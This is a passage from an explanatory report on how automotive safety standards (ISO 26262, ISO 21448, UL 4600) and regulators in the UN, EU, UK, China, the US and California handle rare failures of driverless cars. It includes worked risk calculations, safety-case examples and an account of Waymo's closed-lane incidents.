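These limits make sense for random hardware faults because engineers can measure how often similar parts wear out or are hit by particles. Software doesn't wear out. In the left-turn example, every car had the same wrong constant from the moment of the update, and the traffic determined how often it caused a failure.

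*Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a review for the US government of a 2009 draft, concludes that software has no failure rate. This is true of software as a component, but a program running in a particular city does fail at some average rate, because the situations that expose its mistakes arrive more or less at random. That rate may differ in another city or after an update. The same applies to a trained network. If radiation flips one of its stored weights, that is a random hardware fault and counts towards the limit, but a bad weight produced by training is present in every car, and hardware calculations don't include it.

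ISO 26262 therefore controls software through the way people develop it. Higher levels require more rigorous specification, design, testing and change management. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that the only error-handling method the standard highly recommends at level C is graceful degradation, which means carrying on with reduced functions. Level D adds independent parallel redundancy. Van Eikema Hommes considers good development practice necessary but not sufficient, because the standard gives engineers no method for finding design errors that could cause a hazard.

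The standard does allow a numerical argument for software or hardware that has already been in use elsewhere. At level D, the record must show less than one relevant incident per billion hours of use. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours without an incident, or 90 billion miles at 30 mph. These figures help explain why car companies told Van Eikema Hommes that this option was not useful.

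### What the exposure rating does to rare situations

If a fault in a driverless car could kill someone, the required safety level falls from D when the fault is dangerous in the most common situations to A when it is dangerous only in the rarest. This follows from the definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A company with limited time should work harder on a fault that is dangerous on every trip than on one that is dangerous only during a hailstorm.

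The discount for rare situations can mislead when there are many of them. Suppose a malfunction is dangerous in 1,000 situations, each taking up 0.01 per cent of driving time. An engineer who rates them one by one would find very low exposure every time, although together they make up 10 per cent of driving time. The standard limits this problem by requiring each hazard to take the highest level found in any situation. A braking failure, for example, gets level D because it is dangerous in ordinary traffic, and the strict work required at that level also protects the car in a hailstorm.

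This protection fails for functions that a car needs only in rare situations. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) examined a system for emergency evasive manoeuvres. Failures could have catastrophic results, but exposure was so low that the hazards were rated level A or below. The researchers concluded that they could not use these levels to set the system's safety goals, because the system was designed for rare events.

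Exposure ratings are also partly a matter of opinion. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) points out that they depend on the skills and assumptions of the experts, and that companies have a reason to prefer low levels because high ones cost more. Van Eikema Hommes suggested using severity alone to set the level. No one could then argue a fatal hazard down to level A, but most steering and braking hazards would be at the top level, and engineers would need another way to prioritize them. Having someone outside the company check the exposure ratings would be a smaller change.

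### How ISO 21448 deals with unknown situations

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table illustrates the four areas with examples of closed lanes.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A familiar row of cones that the car handles correctly | A new layout that the car would handle correctly |
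| Hazardous | A layout that the car has driven into during a test | A new layout that the car would drive into |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas, the known and the unknown. When a test exposes a hazardous layout, the layout moves from the unknown area to the known one. Engineers can then correct the software so that the layout is no longer hazardous, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude it.

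ISO 21448 assigns no integrity levels. Engineers may drop a hazard only if it is generally controllable or cannot injure anyone, however low its exposure. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* calls this a regression from ISO 26262, because ISO 21448 omits exposure without giving a reason. The omission helps with rare failures, though, at least at this early stage, because engineers cannot drop a fatal hazard by calling it unlikely.

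Engineers next look for triggering conditions, which are conditions within the operational design domain (ODD) that could expose a weakness in sensing, planning or control. They turn these conditions into concrete test scenarios and set a pass mark for each, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes.

An annex to the standard illustrates one technique, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) tries out on an autonomous vehicle. Analysts take each command a controller can give and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, or to give it too early, too late or for too long. They then look for what could cause each unsafe case. For example, the command "move into the left lane" is unsafe if that lane is closed. Possible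 causes of giving it anyway include an outdated map, cones that the cameras missed in the dark, and a planner that rates something in the car's own lane as more dangerous.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes identifying every functional insufficiency with all its triggering conditions as practically impossible. It recommends stopping the search when the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means that reducing it further would take far more resources than the benefit justifies. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires estimating the risk from whatever the search has missed.

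### Arguing that the remaining risk is small enough

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, but it sets no universal limit. Developers choose their own acceptance criterion, for instance that the system must be at least as safe as existing ones or must prevent more harm than it causes. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the residual risk.

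In the standard's example, an automatic emergency braking system may brake unnecessarily no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, show how the standard turns such a criterion into a test distance. The first step converts the acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour:

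acceptable rate of behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

P₁ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone, P₂ is the probability that nobody then prevents the harm, and P₃ is the probability that the harm is severe. If the behaviour must not occur at all during testing, the zero-failure bound gives a required test distance of 3.0 divided by the acceptable rate of the behaviour, at 95 per cent confidence.

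Counting entries into closed lanes instead of injuries can greatly reduce the miles needed to demonstrate that a car meets a safety target. Suppose a developer accepts one serious injury to a road worker per billion freeway miles. Suppose also that when a car enters a closed lane, there is a 10 per cent chance that a worker is in its path, a 20 per cent chance that neither the car nor the worker then avoids a collision, and a 50 per cent chance that the collision causes a serious injury. Each entry then has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious injury, so the car may enter a closed lane once every 10 million miles. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million freeway miles without an entry, while demonstrating the injury rate directly takes 3 billion miles without an injury.

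All these inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation* objects that the standard's example treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. A car that slows down near cones gives workers more time to escape than one that speeds up, so data from human drivers could give the wrong P₂. The example also assumes that only one behaviour causes the harm. If cars also injure workers by braking too late behind a stopped truck, the limit has to cover both behaviours. If each is allowed half of the limit, the test for closed lanes doubles to 60 million miles.

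In another approach in the standard, engineers estimate how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the car then responds wrongly. Suppose a car passes a closed lane every 1,000 freeway miles. If it is to enter one no more than once every 10 million miles, it can get at most 1 closure in 10,000 wrong. Engineers could test this on 30,000 closures without driving the miles between them. If they have 97.5 per cent confidence in each estimate, they have at least 95 per cent confidence in the combined result.

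But 30,000 closures with the same layout would be nearly worthless. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that triggering conditions generally depend on the scenario, and that the standard requires developers to account for this. Night work, for example, combines darkness, floodlights and unusual vehicles.

In a study funded by the supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, including simulation, Bayesian statistics and the calculations above. They found that some were promising, but none could fully replace tests on real roads. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

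ISO 21448 also requires developers to keep monitoring a system in service and to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right. That check depends on the quality of the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned path. If the monitor's log counts failures but doesn't distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

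### A closed freeway lane under both standards

Suppose a memory fault deletes the cones from a driverless car's object list, and the car enters a closed lane at freeway speed. Under ISO 26262, the severity is S3 because road workers could die, and the controllability is C3. If engineers give closed lanes an exposure of E2, the three ratings add up to 8 and the required integrity level is B. If they describe the hazard more broadly as "the car leaves its safe path on a freeway", the exposure is E4 and the level is D. The broader description is better because the same fault could also delete a stopped car from the list.

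Level D allows the hardware to cause this hazard about once every 3 billion miles at 30 mph, and it requires engineers to develop the related software by the strictest methods. But Waymo gave only software causes for the closed-lane events of May 2026, so the same events could have happened in cars with perfect hardware.

ISO 26262 covers the software problem if the specification prohibited the planner from entering a closed lane and a coding mistake made it enter one, because that is a malfunction. If the planner weighted the hazards as its designers intended, the problem was a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers.

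Under ISO 21448, the hazard would stay on the list even if vehicles rarely encountered it. Engineers would look for triggering conditions such as widely spaced cones, darkness, or a lane closed at short notice. After the events in April and May, at least some of these conditions were known to be hazardous. Waymo restricted freeway driving and later updated the software, which are the kinds of measures the standard calls for. The standard also requires evidence that the corrected system meets its acceptance criterion in both familiar layouts and ones nobody has recorded.

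Waymo's cars had eight events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Under the invented limit of one entry per 10 million miles, that would be acceptable only if they had driven about 80 million freeway miles in those five weeks. Waymo reported about 51 million miles for the whole second quarter of 2026. A company that had set such a limit in advance would have had a clear reason to stop freeway service well before the eighth event. Waymo has not published a limit, if it had one.

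### New documents for AI and automated driving

Neither standard was written mainly for trained networks, so ISO has added more specialised documents. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a framework for building convincing safety claims about such components, which tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For the closed lane, it focuses on the network and its data, such as whether the training set contained enough closures at night and whether the labels were right.

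ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a complete ADS. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft that suggested testing Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, over about the same real-world distance as current Level 2 driver assistance. They point out that using the Level 2 method to derive the distance for higher levels would make the requirement impractical. The draft's suggestion therefore seems to be based on how far companies can feasibly drive rather than how far they would need to drive to demonstrate a given risk. It would be defensible only if simulation and other evidence made up the difference.

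Both documents have a lower status than a full international standard. PAS stands for "publicly available specification" and TS for "technical specification", formats that ISO uses when a subject is still developing.

ISO 26262 is under revision. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as managing changes and software tools. The draft still excludes a system's nominal performance, so ISO 21448 will continue to cover cars that work as designed but drive badly. The draft also exempts systems already under development when the new edition is published.

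In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL Solutions did not expect the new edition before 2027. The company expected it to adapt the standard's software part for machine learning, add guidance on handling training data, and cover systems that must keep working after a fault.

### Aircraft, trains and ships

Civil aviation sets a stricter numerical target than the car industry. Engineers sort failure conditions into five categories by their effect, from no effect on safety to catastrophic. A catastrophic condition must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), a tenth of the level D limit for cars. As in the car industry, meeting this limit is not proof that software is safe, so aviation also relies on strict software development processes.

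Those processes depend on engineers being able to trace each line of code back to a requirement, which they cannot do for the weights of a neural network. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, responded in 2024 with guidance on machine learning that assists human crews or works alongside them. EASA asks developers to justify their training data and learning process as well as the finished program. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning.

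European railway standards use safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. A level 4 function may fail dangerously once in every 100 million to one billion hours, and the higher of these rates equals the level D limit for cars. Trains also have the advantage that a signalling system that detects a fault can usually make them safe by stopping them, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Schildbach argues that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function makes a car safe, as it does for many driver-assistance functions. An ADS on a freeway is more like an aircraft, because it has to keep operating at least until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

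The International Maritime Organization has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Under the timetable it set in 2025, a voluntary code would follow in 2026 and a mandatory one would enter into force in 2032. The code sets goals and lets designers choose how to meet them. This suits a technology that is still changing, but it leaves approving authorities more to judge than a fixed failure rate would.

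### Can engineers list failures in advance?

Critics object that all these methods depend on a list of things that could go wrong. Van Eikema Hommes argues that traditional techniques start from the failure of individual parts and quickly become impractical for complex systems. A system can be unsafe even when no part has failed. Schildbach adds that an automated vehicle faces so many tasks and conditions that the number of requirements grows enormously and may even become infinite.

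One reply is that a good method can identify failures that nobody has experienced. The NHTSA study listed 24 functions of a lane-centring system and applied guide words such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction" to each. This gave 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. A separate analysis with STPA found 1,005 possible causes. The study warns that its list of malfunctions is not exhaustive, and it leaves out perception failures.

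Engineers can apply guide words only to functions that someone has listed. For example, the guide word "incorrect" could have exposed the weakness behind the Cruise dragging, but only if the list included "work out where a collision occurred".

ISO 21448 can also be defended as designed for incomplete lists of triggering conditions, because it explicitly includes unknown scenarios and requires monitoring after release. Schildbach also suggests reducing the number of conditions by restricting cars to well-defined environments. These measures help, but the calculations behind them can still depend on the list being complete. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation* proposes to repair the standard's formula by adding up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This assumes that harm arises only from combinations that engineers have identified.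 Engineers must estimate any risk from other combinations separately, for example from the share of situations in road tests that are new.

The objection is much stronger for causes than for their effects on the vehicle. The NHTSA analysts used two methods to look for vehicle-level hazards. One found five and the other six, and the analysts merged them into five, including too little steering, too much steering and an unexpected loss of lane centring. The same people applied both methods, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, a car can move wrongly in only a limited number of ways, while the causes may be endless. A safeguard that responds to the movement, such as a separate check that keeps the car from driving fast near pedestrians, can therefore protect against causes missing from the list, provided it detects the pedestrians.

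## Safety cases, approval and supervision in service

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 produce hazard ratings, test results and estimated failure rates, but somebody still has to decide whether these show that the car is safe. To support that decision, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California rules adopted in April 2026 and new United Nations rules both require a safety case for driverless cars.

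### A small safety case for school buses

Suppose a developer wants to show that its driverless car is acceptably safe around school buses in one city. It could claim that the car illegally passes no more than 1 in 10,000 of the school buses it meets that have stopped for children. This is better than claiming that "the car handles school buses safely", which is too vague to disprove. The 1 in 10,000 limit is invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own limit, for example from how often an illegal pass injures a child.

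In a safety case, the developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it. For each smaller claim, the developer lists the supporting evidence and any reasons to doubt the claim even if that evidence is accurate.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus and its signals | Recorded and staged encounters by day, at night and in rain | A truck hides the stop arm, or a district uses an unusual bus |
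| The car stays stopped until the signals end | Staged tests of the planner | Another rule, such as making way for priority vehicles, overrides this one |
| Remote assistants answer questions about buses correctly | Training records and practice questions | The agent cannot see the stop arm, or the question is ambiguous |
| A software update does not weaken any of this | Repeated tests before each release | Engineers repeat the tests only after changing code that deals with buses |

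By the zero-failure bound, 30,000 varied encounters without an illegal pass would support the main claim with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the software version used in them. No developer will collect 30,000 new encounters on real roads for every release, so the argument relies heavily on the claim about updates, which Waymo's August 2025 release would have defeated.

These doubts are easy to list now, but a team filling in the table in July 2025 might well have left out the conflict with priority vehicles.

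The people who write a safety case also usually want it to succeed. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official British inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft in service for so long must be safe. The company hired as independent adviser had not examined the work properly.

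### What UL 4600 asks of a developer

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, evaluators mainly assess the safety case. Koopman was one of the standard's main authors. It gives developers long lists of topics, from map errors to maintenance, and they generally have to cover each topic or explain why it does not apply. The lists cannot name every hazard, but they make it harder to overlook a whole subject. The standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

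UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. The assessor looks for gaps in the argument and for evidence that does not support its claim. In the school bus case, an assessor might ask which other features can make a stationary car move off. The Nimrod inquiry showed that independence helps only if the assessor is skilled enough and reads closely enough to find such gaps.

After launch, developers keep checking the safety case using safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that show whether a claim still holds. A company may track hundreds of figures, such as waiting times and hard braking, but a figure is a safety performance indicator only if a bad value would contradict a claim in the safety case.

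Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses each school day. If the car passes 1 in 10,000 of them illegally, there should be one such event every 10 school days, or 0.1 a day. The chance of three or more in one day is then:

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.000155, or about 1 in 6,500

Three illegal passes in a day would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is false. The developer should restrict the cars near school buses and review the safety argument without waiting for an injury.

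A single event can also require engineers to re-examine the safety case, even when the number of events is still within its limit. Suppose the fleet has only one illegal pass in a month, and it happened because a remote assistant misunderstood an ambiguous question. If engineers based the safety case on the assumption that assistants always understand the question, the argument is wrong even though the rate is acceptable. They then have to add the new cause, look for similar ones and check whether the safety claim still holds. If the distribution of causes has a heavy tail, many unexpected events will come from rare causes that the safety case didn't cover.

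Indicators also depend on someone noticing the event. A car that mistakes a school bus for an ordinary bus will not log a violation, so the developer needs a separate check, such as staff who review recordings or reports from the school district. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a summary by a service that tracks vehicle regulation, draft guidance for the new UN rules also covers safety performance indicators.

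### Waymo's framework and what outsiders can check

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe how the company builds its safety case. They divide hazards into those that come from the vehicle's design, from its driving behaviour and from running the service. The school bus release would belong under driving behaviour, and the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut under running the service. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and continues to collect evidence after launch. Reviewers judge whether each piece of evidence is credible separately from whether it is favourable.

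Waymo has published its method but not the full argument for a particular release. Outsiders can see that the framework deals with software changes, but they cannot check which tests the August 2025 release passed or what limit, if any, Waymo had set for illegal passes. The IIHS study supports Waymo's claim of a low crash rate, but it examined results on the road, not the reasoning behind a release.

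### Who has to be convinced

The law in each country determines who has to accept the developer's argument, and whether that happens before or after the cars carry passengers.

| Rules | Who decides before launch | What happens after launch |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | A national type-approval authority | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports dangerous occurrences |
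| European Union | A national type-approval authority | The manufacturer reports, and authorities can withdraw approval |
| United Kingdom (scheme not yet fully running) | The transport secretary | The government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation |
| China | National ministries for the vehicle, cities for the roads | The manufacturer registers software updates, and authorities can order recalls |
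| United States, federal | The manufacturer itself | NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates and can order recalls |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |

**The United Nations rules.** The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Neither text binds manufacturers by itself yet, although CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* described them as uniform international requirements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, has a six-month waiting period. A United Nations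 notice (2026) dated 30 July states that it will enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It can therefore enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027.

The rules rely more on a safety case, safety management and reporting in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits unknown hazards, because no regulator can write a test for a situation nobody has imagined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must validate the system in simulation, on a test track and on real roads. The safety management system also needs an independent audit, according to Alvarez's *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). After launch, manufacturers must report critical and significant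 occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

A flexible rule depends on the authorities that apply it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities would also cover countries that only accept approvals granted elsewhere. The British representative replied that they would cover only the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore enter many markets by convincing one authority, and a hazard which that authority overlooked would reach all of them. The drafting group still has work to finish, and the UN working party is seeking a three-year extension of its mandate for this, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework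 in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, review its safety evidence and run scenario tests. The manufacturer must look for hazards beyond the listed scenarios and report safety-critical occurrences in service.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, as published in 2022, is unusual in suggesting a numerical acceptance criterion. Its indicative figure is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. This is about a third of the rate for human drivers in the United States, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. Demonstrating the EU figure through test driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at that speed. A manufacturer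 may justify another measure, but the figure gives an authority something to compare with the developer's estimate.

Authorities in different countries also need to apply the rules in the same way. The European Commission (2025) published its first interpretation of the rules in 2024. It added a supplement on safety management and remote operation in early 2025, and then another on the authorities' own tests and the operational design domain (ODD).

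The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but harder to measure. British courts already use a similar standard for careless driving, which they judge against what they would expect of a competent and careful driver.

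The effect of this standard on rare hazards depends on how officials apply it. If they apply it to overall safety, a fleet could still pass despite a rare mistake by avoiding many ordinary crashes. If they apply it to each kind of situation, the Cruise car in San Francisco would have failed for driving on after hitting a pedestrian, however good its average safety record. The Act's wording suggests overall safety, but the Act also requires that an authorised vehicle can drive safely and legally, which allows officials to judge particular behaviour.

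The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold certain safety information. The offence matters for rare failures because outsiders often learn of them only from the company. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

**China.** Chinese ministries set up a pilot programme in November 2023 in which national authorities admit a vehicle model and cities allow it onto chosen roads. Since 2025 manufacturers have had to register over-the-air software updates with the industry ministry before installing them. This gives officials a chance to notice a risky change, but they do not necessarily test the new software. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN drafting group that a national regulation would follow the UN draft but add more detailed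 provisions. Detailed tests are easier to enforce than a broad duty to be safe, but developers can prepare their cars specifically for the tests.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none requires a test of how well an ADS drives. A company whose car meets those standards does not need NHTSA to approve a safety case before launching it as a robotaxi. For unknown hazards, the federal system therefore relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, all of which come after the cars are on the road.

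NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* sought the public's views on the UN draft and on how it might relate to future American rules. In October 2026 NHTSA submitted to the UN group a paper whose potential chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), but this list places no duty on manufacturers.

### California's permit

California fills part of this gap with a state permit. Under new rules announced on 28 April in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to launch a service. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that a robotaxi operator also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate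 requirements haven't changed under the new rules.

Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. For cars, that distance is only enough to check basic competence. If a car drives the minimum 100,000 miles over both phases without an injury crash, the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of up to 30 injury crashes per million miles, eight times the human rate in Waymo's comparison.

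Approval therefore depends mainly on the safety case. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a structured argument that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", and sets no numerical limit. The company must describe its evidence on functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. It must also explain when its cars request remote help and give the average and maximum communication delay. The description of testing "may include" how the company covers unknown unsafe scenarios. That wording is weak for the hazards that are hardest to find, but the DMV can request more information and consult outside experts.

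The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to approve a complete application if the testing satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The signatory certifies the contents under penalty of perjury. The DMV receives a comprehensive description of the safety case, which may be less than the full case.

A company must have an amendment approved before it moves to another area or type of road, removes a weather restriction, adds a vehicle model or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. For cars, an amendment usually requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Ordinary software releases are not on the list, so a release like Waymo's in August 2025 could reach every car without a new application, even though it changed how the cars behaved near children.

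### What California learns after launch

After approval, companies send the DMV their mileage every quarter, their federal crash reports, and a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. These notices can reveal dangerous behaviour that has not caused a crash, but only when an officer sees it.

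The definitions in the rules affect what the DMV learns. Companies must report an "immobilization" when a car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs somebody to retrieve or drive it. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco power cut, fewer than 64 could have met this definition, although many of the others may have obstructed traffic.

The rules also require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the power cut, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. Companies must direct their fleets to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of a request. That deadline applies only to sending the instruction, so a car that is waiting for a remote assistant could still be in the way much later.

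The DMV can request details of every incident of a particular kind, along with the causes and the software version.

### Restricting part of a service

The previous California rules, as listed in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, had section headings for suspending and revoking a permit but none for restricting it. Under the new rules, the DMV can restrict a permit by reducing the fleet, shortening operating hours, requiring a person in the car, or excluding certain areas, types of road or weather. This allows the DMV to address one weakness without stopping the rest of the service.

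The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which the law defines as a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur before an investigation is complete. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The order that barred Waymo from California's freeways in November 2026 closely fits this power. It excluded one type of road, where workers were at risk, while Waymo continued to run its city service, which CBS News reports provides more than half a million trips a week. To have the order lifted, the company has to supply the evidence, as it did for the original permit.

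The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend any cars under an open federal recall of their ADS. Because Waymo's software recalls usually cover every car, this could stop a whole service over a fault that matters on only a few roads. Waymo declared a defect after a single odd event on a flooded road. The risk of suspension could discourage companies from doing that, while a targeted restriction gives them less reason to delay.

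### Checking before launch or watching afterwards

The best argument for approval before launch is that a reviewer can find bad decisions without predicting the exact crash. Before the Tempe crash, for example, a competent outsider could have questioned Uber's one-second wait, the disabled Volvo system and the one-person crews. Arizona required no such review, and the NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. A regulator also has more influence before launch, because delaying a launch disrupts few people, while stopping an established service may strand thousands.

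The case for supervising automated cars after launch is that rare hazards appear only after millions of miles, roads change, and later releases may behave differently from the one the regulator approved. Delaying launch can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated that introducing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives in the long run than waiting until they are nearly perfect. If Waymo's injury figures are right, its fleet prevents about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, or roughly 157 over the 50.7 million miles it drove in the second quarter of 2026.

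But that reasoning assumes the cars are already safer, and a developer cannot show this before launch with a few hundred thousand miles of driving. Waymo and Cruise both had permission to operate in San Francisco, though their early crash rates were very different. An approval process should at least require a company to explain why its cars will resemble the safer fleet.

Supervision also takes time, and a larger fleet can do more harm before the regulator acts. About six weeks passed between Waymo's first closed-lane event of autumn 2026 and the DMV's order. Suppose a new fault seriously injures someone every 10 million miles and a regulator needs six weeks to act. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cause an average of 2.4 serious injuries before the order, while one that drives 100,000 miles a week would cause 0.06. Starting with a small fleet therefore limits the harm from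 faults that neither the company nor the regulator has foreseen. California asks applicants to describe their planned operations and lets the DMV reduce a fleet after a problem, but its rules set no general limit on fleet size at launch.
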